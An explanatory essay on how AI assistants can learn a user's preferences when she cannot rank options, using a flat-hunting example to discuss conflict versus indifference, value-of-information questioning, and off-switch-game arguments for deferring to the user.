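In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person as having several priorities with different weights. They add up the evidence for each option separately. A person is in conflict if there is strong evidence for both options, as when a runaway trolley could hit either one's mother or 1,000 strangers. A person is indifferent if no priority gives much evidence either way, as when the trolley could hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich.

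To apply this to the flats, we give cost and nearness equal weights and divide the scores by ten. Flat A's five-point lead on cost then counts as 0.25 in its favour, and B's lead on nearness counts the same. The person is indifferent if the total evidence is below one threshold. Otherwise, the person is in conflict if the difference between the two sides, as a share of the total, is below a second threshold. Both thresholds are 0.25 in the table.

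| Comparison | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Difference as a share of the total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% | conflict |
| A+ against B | 0.275 | 0.25 | 5% | conflict |
| C against B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 33% | prefers C |
| A+ against A | 0.025 | 0 | 100% | indifferent |

The first threshold stops the model from treating trivial trade-offs as hard choices, which was a problem for Wang's ensemble of reward models. But it also means the model counts Maya as indifferent between A+ and A, although she would surely take the lower rent. "Indifferent" here means that the difference falls below the threshold, even if it would decide an actual choice.

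Flanigan and Si used simulated people to estimate how much forced answers impair learning. The learner tried to recover the weights each simulated person gave to five priorities by asking about pairs of candidates for some benefit. It assumed ordinary Bradley–Terry noise. When a simulated person was in conflict or indifferent, they picked a candidate in one of three ways. Flanigan and Si repeated each test with 40 sets of weights, again with both thresholds at 0.25.

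| How the person broke the deadlock | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important priority that favoured one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate more like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are shares of what was at stake in the learner's later choices. They were small on average, but the learned weights were less accurate, with errors between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. For example, when people followed their most important priority, the learner gave that priority too much weight in 38 of 40 runs. An assistant might therefore choose well in typical cases but occasionally make a serious mistake, and it might give Maya a misleading account of what she cares about.

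Letting people report indecision also made learning faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports had a weight error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on a scale where the maximum is 2. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014, compared with 0.34 for a learner that discarded the reports and 0.16 for one given forced answers that perfectly matched its assumptions. The reports helped because "I can't decide" means that the evidence is weak or nearly balanced, which rules out many possible weights. The idealised forced answers did better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about most pairs.

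### One button or two?

Flanigan and Si also compared separate buttons for conflict and indifference with a single button for both. The learner recovered the weights almost equally fast either way. If the learner's model of the person is right, it can use the learned weights and thresholds to infer whether a press of the single button meant conflict or indifference.

A single button doesn't record whether the person is indifferent or conflicted. Maya would press the same button for A against B and for two identical flats. Flanigan and Si argue that the distinction is valuable in itself, because indifference shows where a decision rule can be flexible and conflict shows where a choice is morally difficult. A second button would also let the assistant check its model. If it had inferred that Maya was indifferent between two flats, her report of a conflict would show that something was wrong.

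These results come from simulated people who report their own state accurately, apart from some random noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people may press an indecision button to avoid the effort of deciding. The learner also chose its own questions, and the benefits may be smaller when it can't. The results are less useful for telling ignorance from a gap, because the simulated people never lack a fact. Neither button is meant for someone like unsure Maya. If she pressed "conflict" because she was waiting for the surgeon's call, the learner would infer that her priorities were closely balanced.

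### How much does one answer tell an assistant?

Suppose an assistant knows that Maya either has a gap or is unsure of her preference, and considers the two equally likely. It also believes that people with a gap say "I can't rank these" 80% of the time and that unsure people say it 20% of the time, perhaps because most of them ask for information instead. If Maya gives this answer, Bayes' rule makes the probability of a gap

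(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If unsure people also gave this answer 80% of the time, the probability would stay at 50%, and the assistant would learn nothing about which state she was in. The same would be true if both groups gave it 5% of the time, because only the ratio between the two rates matters.

| How often people with a gap say it | How often unsure people say it | Probability of a gap after one such answer |
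|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |

The result also depends on the starting probability. If the assistant had initially put the chance of a gap at only 10%, the same answer would raise it to about 31% with the rates in the first row.

Asking Maya the same question again adds little, because she would probably repeat her first answer for the same reason, whatever it was. If the two answers were independent, the rates in the first row would raise the probability of a gap from 50% to 94%. A different question could add more, such as whether any further fact would help her choose. Suppose 75% of people with a gap say no, compared with 25% of unsure people. If her answers to the two questions are independent once we know which state she is in, a "no" raises the probability of a gap from 80% to 92%, and a "yes" lowers it to 57%.

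All these rates are invented. In the kidney pilot, people chose the coin in 30% of their answers, but nobody knows which of them had gaps. Without separate rates for people with a gap and people who are unsure, an assistant can't work out how much weight to give the answer.

### Can people tell a gap from uncertainty?

Wang doubts that extra answer options would help. Incommensurability is not a familiar idea, and an "incommensurable" option is useful only if people can reliably distinguish it from uncertainty and indifference. Wang thinks this takes careful conceptual work that developers can't reasonably expect from a whole population. Asking a small group of trained experts instead would make the data unrepresentative and less democratic.

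The objection is strong against a single button. People in the kidney studies seem to have chosen the coin for several reasons, and the models with four answers assume that people use each answer as intended. The objection is weaker against an assistant that serves one person and can ask follow-up questions. Maya doesn't need the concept of incommensurability to say whether she is waiting for news. The assistant also doesn't need a representative sample, because it is trying to learn only her preferences.

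Some evidence suggests that people's reports about hard choices are informative. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeated some comparisons between kidney patients across several sessions. How consistently people answered was associated with how long they took and, more clearly, with how difficult they found the comparison. But a comparison can be difficult because a person has no ranking or because they lack a fact, so this doesn't show that people can tell the two apart.

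Interviews come closer. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked 20 members of the public to explain their kidney decisions. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, even noting that more information about the patients might change their decisions. Four changed their opinions during the discussion. Flanigan and Si found hedging, self-correction or other signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 transcripts. One person, torn between two patients, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." People can therefore describe missing information and painful trade-offs without philosophical training, though neither study checked whether the descriptions were right.

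Three follow-up questions might separate the cases that a single button mixes together.

| Question | What it might separate | What researchers have done so far |
|---|---|---|
| Why can't you rank them? | conflict, missing facts and reluctance to decide | Keswani and colleagues collected explanations, and Flanigan and Si propose asking for them to discover people's priorities |
| Would any fact help? | uncertainty from a gap | some people in the interviews raised this themselves, but it is only a proposal as a test for gaps |
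| Would a small bonus settle it? | indifference from both of the others | economists have used small payments in real choices, but asking about a bonus after "I can't rank these" is a proposal |

The first question is the easiest to ask, but its answers are probably the hardest to interpret. Maya might say "they're just so different" because she has a gap, or because she hasn't yet thought about how much money matters to her. Flanigan and Si suggest using people's explanations to expand the list of priorities, then reinterpreting those people's earlier answers. For example, if Maya mentioned that she needs a quiet street, the assistant might find that noise explains what looked like a conflict between cost and nearness.

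Asking whether a fact would help works better if the question names the fact. The assistant could ask which flat Maya would want if her mother recovered well, and which if she didn't. If Maya is unsure, she would say A and then B, but if she has a gap, she would say both times that she couldn't rank them. A general question such as "Is there anything you'd like to know?" is less reliable, because someone with a gap may hope that more information would settle the choice for her, and someone who is unsure may not realise which fact she needs.

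In moral choices, the missing fact may concern other decisions. Flanigan and Si give the example of dividing two goods between two people. Someone who wants an equal division can't say who should get the first good without knowing who will get the second. If the survey asks only about the first good, "I can't rank these" may be the most accurate answer available, even though the person has a complete ranking of the possible divisions.

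The bonus question has the same limits as a real bonus, and Maya would only be predicting her own choice. She might say that £20 off the rent wouldn't matter and then take the cheaper flat when the landlord offered the discount.

Researchers could measure how well these questions work by creating the uncertainty themselves. They could give all participants the same difficult choice, withhold an important fact from half of them, and ask everyone all three questions. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how strongly each answer points to a missing fact. It would be harder to measure how often people with a gap in their preferences give each answer, because some people with all the facts would still be unsure if they hadn't thought enough about the choice.

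## Why does each case call for a different response?

Follow-up questions give an assistant some idea of why Maya can't rank two flats, but it still has to decide what to do. The argument for letting its response depend on the reason runs as follows:

1. A question about what Maya prefers is useful as information only if her answer could show the assistant that a different flat would suit her better.
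2. If she has a preference that the assistant doesn't know, her answer can show this.
3. If she has a gap, no answer can show it, because she prefers neither flat.
4. Either way, someone has to choose a flat or accept going without one.

If the assistant doesn't know Maya's preference, it lacks information. It can ask her, watch what she chooses elsewhere, or hedge with a compromise such as flat D if it can't reach her. If Maya has a gap in her preferences, there is no answer to find, and the assistant shouldn't invent one. Someone still has to decide, and the assistant needs to know whether that decision is its own to make. If Maya herself is unsure, there is an answer she doesn't know yet, so the assistant should ring the surgeon.

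### What a question is worth

Decision theorists measure the usefulness of a question by its *value of information*, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI agents that must either ask the user something or act:

value of a question = expected worth of the best option after the answer − expected worth of the best option now.

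The agent asks only if this value is greater than the cost of asking, which includes the user's time and effort.

Suppose settled Maya's weight on cost, *w*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Flat A is worth 3 + 5*w* and flat B is worth 8 − 5*w*, so each is worth 5.5 on average. If the assistant learns her weight before choosing, it can pick the better flat, which is worth 5.5 plus five times the distance between *w* and 0.5. That distance averages 0.05, so the better flat is worth 5.75 on average, and learning the weight is worth 0.25. Asking which flat she prefers is worth just as much, because the assistant only needs to know whether her weight is above or below 0.5.

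The value also depends on which flats are available. In the table, A+ is again flat A with a cost score of 8.5.

| Flats available | Choosing now | Learning her weight first | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5.5 | 5.75 | 0.25 |
| A+ and B | 5.75 | 5.90 | 0.15 |
| A, B and C | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The assistant is equally uncertain about Maya's weight in all three rows, but asking about it is useless when C is available, because C is the best flat at every weight. For this reason, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) objects to choosing questions by how much uncertainty they would remove.

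If Maya has a gap, the question has no true answer and the assistant has no better flat to discover, so the gain of 0.25 disappears. The current methods of Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model imagine what the user might want, predict the user's reply, and work out how much that reply would help. Even if Maya has a gap, such a method would predict that she would name A half the time and B half the time, and would still credit the question with a gain of 0.25.

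These methods work well against ignorance. Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping. In a household planning task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Neither study tested gaps, because every task had a hidden goal or preference to find.

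Sometimes it is better to act first and let the user object. Suppose Maya has a settled preference between two flats and could switch within a day for a small fee. An assistant that picked one without asking would be wrong half the time, so on average she would pay half the fee. Acting first is better if the fee is less than twice what she would pay to avoid a question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their method often skipped the question when users could correct it afterwards. If Maya had a gap instead, she would have no reason to pay the fee, and the assistant might mistake her silence for approval.

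### What each mistake costs

Suppose the assistant wrongly concludes that settled Maya has a gap and picks a flat at random. She loses 0.25 points on average across the possible weights, and a full point if her weight is 0.6 and the assistant picks B. The assistant can also repeat the mistake, because once it has recorded "no preference" it has no reason to ask again. Over 20 similar choices, she would lose about five points, which a single question could have prevented.

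The opposite mistake is to treat a gap in the principal's preferences as the assistant's own ignorance and keep asking. Suppose Maya says she can't rank the flats, but the assistant's model of her can't represent that reply. The model's range of weights stays the same, so another question still seems to be worth 0.25. If each question places a burden of 0.1 on her, the burden of three questions is greater than the answer would have been worth even if her preferences were settled. Dong and colleagues limit the number of questions, which would eventually stop the questioning. They also restrict the agent to questions with a fixed list of answers, so if "neither" isn't on the list, Maya has to name a flat she doesn't prefer.

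Pointless questions also use up attention that Maya could give to something else. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents working on several tasks that all depend on the same person, where a question about one task leaves less attention for the others. Asking about the flats a third time might delay a question that Maya could easily answer, such as when to book the removal van.

An assistant that averages the weights makes a less obvious mistake. Suppose the landlord offers flat A for free, which raises its cost score to 10. At the average weight of 0.5, A is then worth 6.5 and B is worth 5.5. The assistant would see a preference as strong as settled Maya's and might sign at once. But Maya still has no preference between the flats, even when A is free. Signing would take away her chance to decide for herself whether to live near her mother, though it wouldn't leave her with a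 flat she likes less.

Even when Maya really has a gap, picking freely more than once can harm her. Suppose the assistant reserves flat A, swaps it for flat B, and then swaps back after A's rent has gone up. She has no preference against either swap, but she ends up paying more for the flat she started with. To prevent this, the assistant should remember what it has given up and refuse any option that is worse than something it gave up at every weight she accepts.

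### Why an uncertain system defers

Instead of asking what Maya prefers, an assistant can propose a flat and let her stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when a system would want to do this. A robot is considering an action with utility *U* for a human. The human knows *U*, but the robot doesn't. It has three options:

- act at once, which gives the human *U*
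- switch itself off, which gives the human 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, so waiting never leads to a loss. Compared with the better of the other two options, the robot's expected gain from waiting is

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E is the average over what the robot thinks *U* might be. The gain is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative.

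Suppose the assistant has reserved flat B and is considering switching to A. For settled Maya, the switch is worth 10*w* − 5, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Switching and not switching are both worth 0 on average, but letting her decide is worth 0.25. This equals the value of asking because her decision reveals which flat she prefers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the same parallel with the value of information.

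Deferring to the human helps when the robot is uncertain what the human wants and the human is good at choosing it. If the robot already knows what the human wants, deferring can't beat the best of its other options, and if the human makes mistakes, deferring may be worse. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

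Smaller errors can have the same effect. Suppose Maya's decisions follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so that she sometimes chooses the flat she likes less. Letting her decide between A and B is then worth only about 0.08. If the rent cut makes the alternative A+, switching without consulting her gains 0.25 on average, while letting her decide gains about 0.23, so an assistant that considered only the average gain would switch without consulting her.

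Suppose Maya has a gap in her preferences and tosses a coin to decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the human's response is unrelated to *U*, the robot does no better by waiting for it than by taking the better of two options, acting or switching off. Their argument therefore gives an assistant no reason to consult Maya about a gap, although it gives a good reason to consult her when she has a preference it doesn't know.

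### Deferring with several utilities

Benavoli and colleagues extend the game to people with several utilities. The human allows the new option only if it is better according to the whole set of utilities, and otherwise keeps the status quo. They conclude that deferring to a rational human is "never dominated", meaning that no other move is at least as good under every utility and better under at least one. With a single utility, they prove the stronger result that an uncertain system always does best by deferring to a rational human.

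The example of the flats shows how much weaker the new conclusion is. Suppose flat B is already reserved, and the assistant knows that Maya has a preferential gap between the flats.

| What the assistant does | Worth at weight 0.4 | Worth at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to A without asking | 5 | 6 |
| Keeps B without asking | 6 | 5 |
| Proposes A and lets Maya decide | 6 | 5 |

No move dominates either letting Maya decide or switching to A without her knowledge. The assistant may therefore defer to her, but this result gives it no reason to. Benavoli and colleagues say the system remains undecided in such cases.

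Even a tiny penalty for consulting Maya removes that permission. If the penalty is 0.01, letting her decide is worth 5.99 and 4.99, and keeping B without asking dominates it. If Maya's preferences are settled, consulting her is worthwhile until the penalty reaches 0.25. For a single utility, Benavoli and colleagues similarly prove that a system with no uncertainty never defers if messages are penalised at all. They advise people who want to keep their supervisory role not to penalise messages.

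The outcome also depends on which flat the assistant reserved first, so an assistant could follow this procedure faithfully and still determine where Maya lives. In the table, she keeps B only because it was the status quo. If the assistant had reserved A and proposed B, she would have kept A.

The claim that deferring is never dominated when the system is uncertain also has a problem. Suppose the assistant has mixed up two listings. The flat it could switch to is either 1.1 points better than B on nearness and 0.9 worse on cost, or 1.1 better on cost and 0.9 worse on nearness. Either way, the flat is 0.3 better at one end of Maya's range of weights and 0.1 worse at the other. If Maya knows which flat it is, she has no preference, so she keeps B. But if both listings are equally likely, switching is 0.1 better on average at both ends, so switching dominates letting her decide. The proof by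 Benavoli and colleagues applies an inequality about the larger of two numbers to each utility separately, but someone who keeps the status quo whenever her utilities conflict doesn't get the larger number on each.

### Asking for information or handing over a decision

If uncertainty gives the assistant no reason to consult Maya about a gap, the need for her permission might. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that offer help without waiting for an instruction. It recommends keeping an agent's beliefs about a user separate from a record of what the user has authorised. Anything the user does can change the beliefs, but only verified consent can change the record. The paper also treats permission as a strict limit, so an agent can't act without consent just because it expects a large benefit.

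Asking Maya "Which flat do you prefer?" requests information, while asking "Which flat should I sign for?" hands her a decision. If Maya has a settled preference, she would give the same answer to both questions, so the difference is easy to miss. If she has a gap in her preferences, she can't truthfully name a flat in answer to the first question, but she can answer the second by choosing one.

Tang and colleagues point out that a question has no positive value as information if its answer changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor its permissions, nor the value of its later actions. Asking Maya to decide changes the assistant's permissions. Suppose staying in her current room is worth 4 to her at every weight, and the assistant may not sign a lease without her consent. Either flat is worth at least 5 at every weight she accepts, so she gains at least a point by consenting to either one. Asking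 her is therefore worthwhile even if it reveals no preference between the flats.

The assistant should then record that Maya chose A, not that she prefers it. If it recorded a preference, it would infer that her weight on cost is above 0.5. It might then apply that weight to her next flat, or to a choice between a well-paid job far away and a worse-paid one nearby. Her consent also covers only this lease.

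Maya may have no preference between two flats but a definite preference about who picks. Perhaps she wants to choose her own home but would rather not be asked about train seats. Asking her in advance who should pick is an ordinary request for information with a true answer, and one answer could apply to many later choices where she has no preference between the options.

### If the assistant should defer either way, why tell the cases apart?

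For a single important choice, when Maya is easy to reach, the assistant largely doesn't need to know whether she has a preference it is unaware of or has none, because it should consult her either way. It can ask "Which flat should I sign for?" whether her preference is settled or has a gap. The question works less well if she is unsure, because it invites her to choose before the surgeon rings.

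Learning more about Maya, though, can remove one reason for consulting her without removing the other. As the assistant learns more about settled Maya, it becomes less uncertain, and the gain from deferring in the off-switch game shrinks towards zero. This is appropriate, because the assistant increasingly knows what she would say. An assistant that becomes certain she has a gap is also no longer uncertain, but it has learned nothing about which lease to sign. If uncertainty were its only reason to consult her, it would stop doing so just when it had found that no preference of hers could guide it.

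Chang similarly contrasts two ways of keeping a human "in the loop". A system uncertain about its reward function can learn it by observing people or interacting with them. The systems Chang wants to build would instead bring in a human because the choice is hard. An assistant could do the same for any gap that matters to its principal.

### Can a question create a preference?

Another objection is that people often make up their minds while answering. If asking Maya which flat she prefers leads her to form a preference, then questions can help with gaps too.

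This is a good reason to talk to her, but talking helps in a different way. The value of 0.25 came from matching the flat to a weight she already had. If she forms a new preference, her weights change. Suppose she decides to be the daughter who lives round the corner, and now accepts only a weight of 0.4. Flat B is one point better than A by that weight, but one point worse by the weight of 0.6, which she also accepted until that morning. We can't say how much she gained from the question without deciding which weight to use.

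The wording of a question also matters more when Maya has no settled preference. Her later choices may expose a wrong answer about a preference she already had, but they may confirm a preference that a leading question caused her to form. An assistant that always mentions the rent first could make her care more about rent, and its records would then make it look as though it had understood her all along.

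Not everyone wants to resolve a gap in their preferences, either. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) models people who dislike facing options they can't rank. It builds on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between *tentative* incompleteness, which more thought or information may resolve, and *assertive* incompleteness, where a person holds that two options can't be ranked. The key factor in the model is whether the person expects to have a ranking by the time of the final choice.

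| Maya's position today | How she ranks having both flats available |
|---|---|
| Prefers A | as good as having only A, and better than having only B |
| Can't rank them but expects to later | better than having only one of them |
| Can't rank them and doesn't expect to | worse than having only one of them |

Postponing therefore has value only if she expects the delay to help. If Maya has a gap and doesn't expect to make up her mind by Friday, a deposit to hold both flats until then only prolongs a choice she would rather not face. Arlegi and colleagues mention the mother in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, whom a Nazi officer forces to choose which of her two children will live. She would very likely have preferred not to have the choice.

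The model is theoretical, and Arlegi and colleagues assume the discomfort instead of measuring it. Many people also want to make an important decision themselves even when it is painful. Still, the model gives the assistant a reason to ask Maya, before it pays a deposit, whether she expects to know by Friday.

### Acting without knowing which case it is

The assistant will rarely be sure whether Maya is settled, is unsure, or has a gap in her preferences. It can still act sensibly by giving each case a probability and weighting what each step would be worth in that case by that probability.

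Asking which flat she prefers is worth 0.25 if she has a settled weight. Calling the surgeon is worth 0.5 if she is unsure and a good recovery is as likely as a bad one. If she has a gap in her preferences, neither step is worth anything. When she says she can't rank the flats, the assistant does what it would have done anyway, so she is no better off at any weight. Suppose each step also makes her worse off by 0.1.

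| Settled | Unsure | Gap | Value of asking her preference | Value of ringing the surgeon | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.175 | 0.10 | ask Maya |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.35 | ring the surgeon |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.025 | 0.05 | hand over the decision, or pick if she has allowed it |

An assistant that accounts for gaps can also stop asking when another question is worth too little. Suppose it starts with a 70% chance that Maya is settled and a 30% chance that she has a gap. A question is worth 0.175, so it asks. Suppose also that settled people say "I can't rank these" 10% of the time and people with a gap say it 80% of the time. If Maya says it, the chance that she is settled falls to about 23%. Another question would be worth less than 0.06, so the assistant stops. An assistant that ignored gaps would still value the next question at 0.25.

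The assistant needs only a rough estimate of how likely each case is. If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1, it should ask whenever the chance that Maya has a settled preference is above 40%, so it should ask whether that chance is 60% or 80%. The threshold falls as the stakes rise. If the choice mattered ten times as much and the penalty stayed the same, the threshold would be 4%. An assistant choosing Maya's home should therefore ask at least once even if it strongly suspects a gap in her preferences, while one choosing her sandwich can usually just pick.

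Her position can also change, for example if the surgeon calls or she makes up her mind. An assistant that has recorded a gap should check again when something relevant happens, but not simply because a week has passed.

The assistant can cover all three cases with one message: "I can't tell which of these you'd want. Do you prefer one, are you waiting to hear something, or should I pick?" If Maya names the flat she prefers, the assistant learns something about her weight. If she mentions the surgeon, it knows whom to call and can try to hold both flats. If she tells it to pick, it may sign for either flat and should not change its estimate of her weight.
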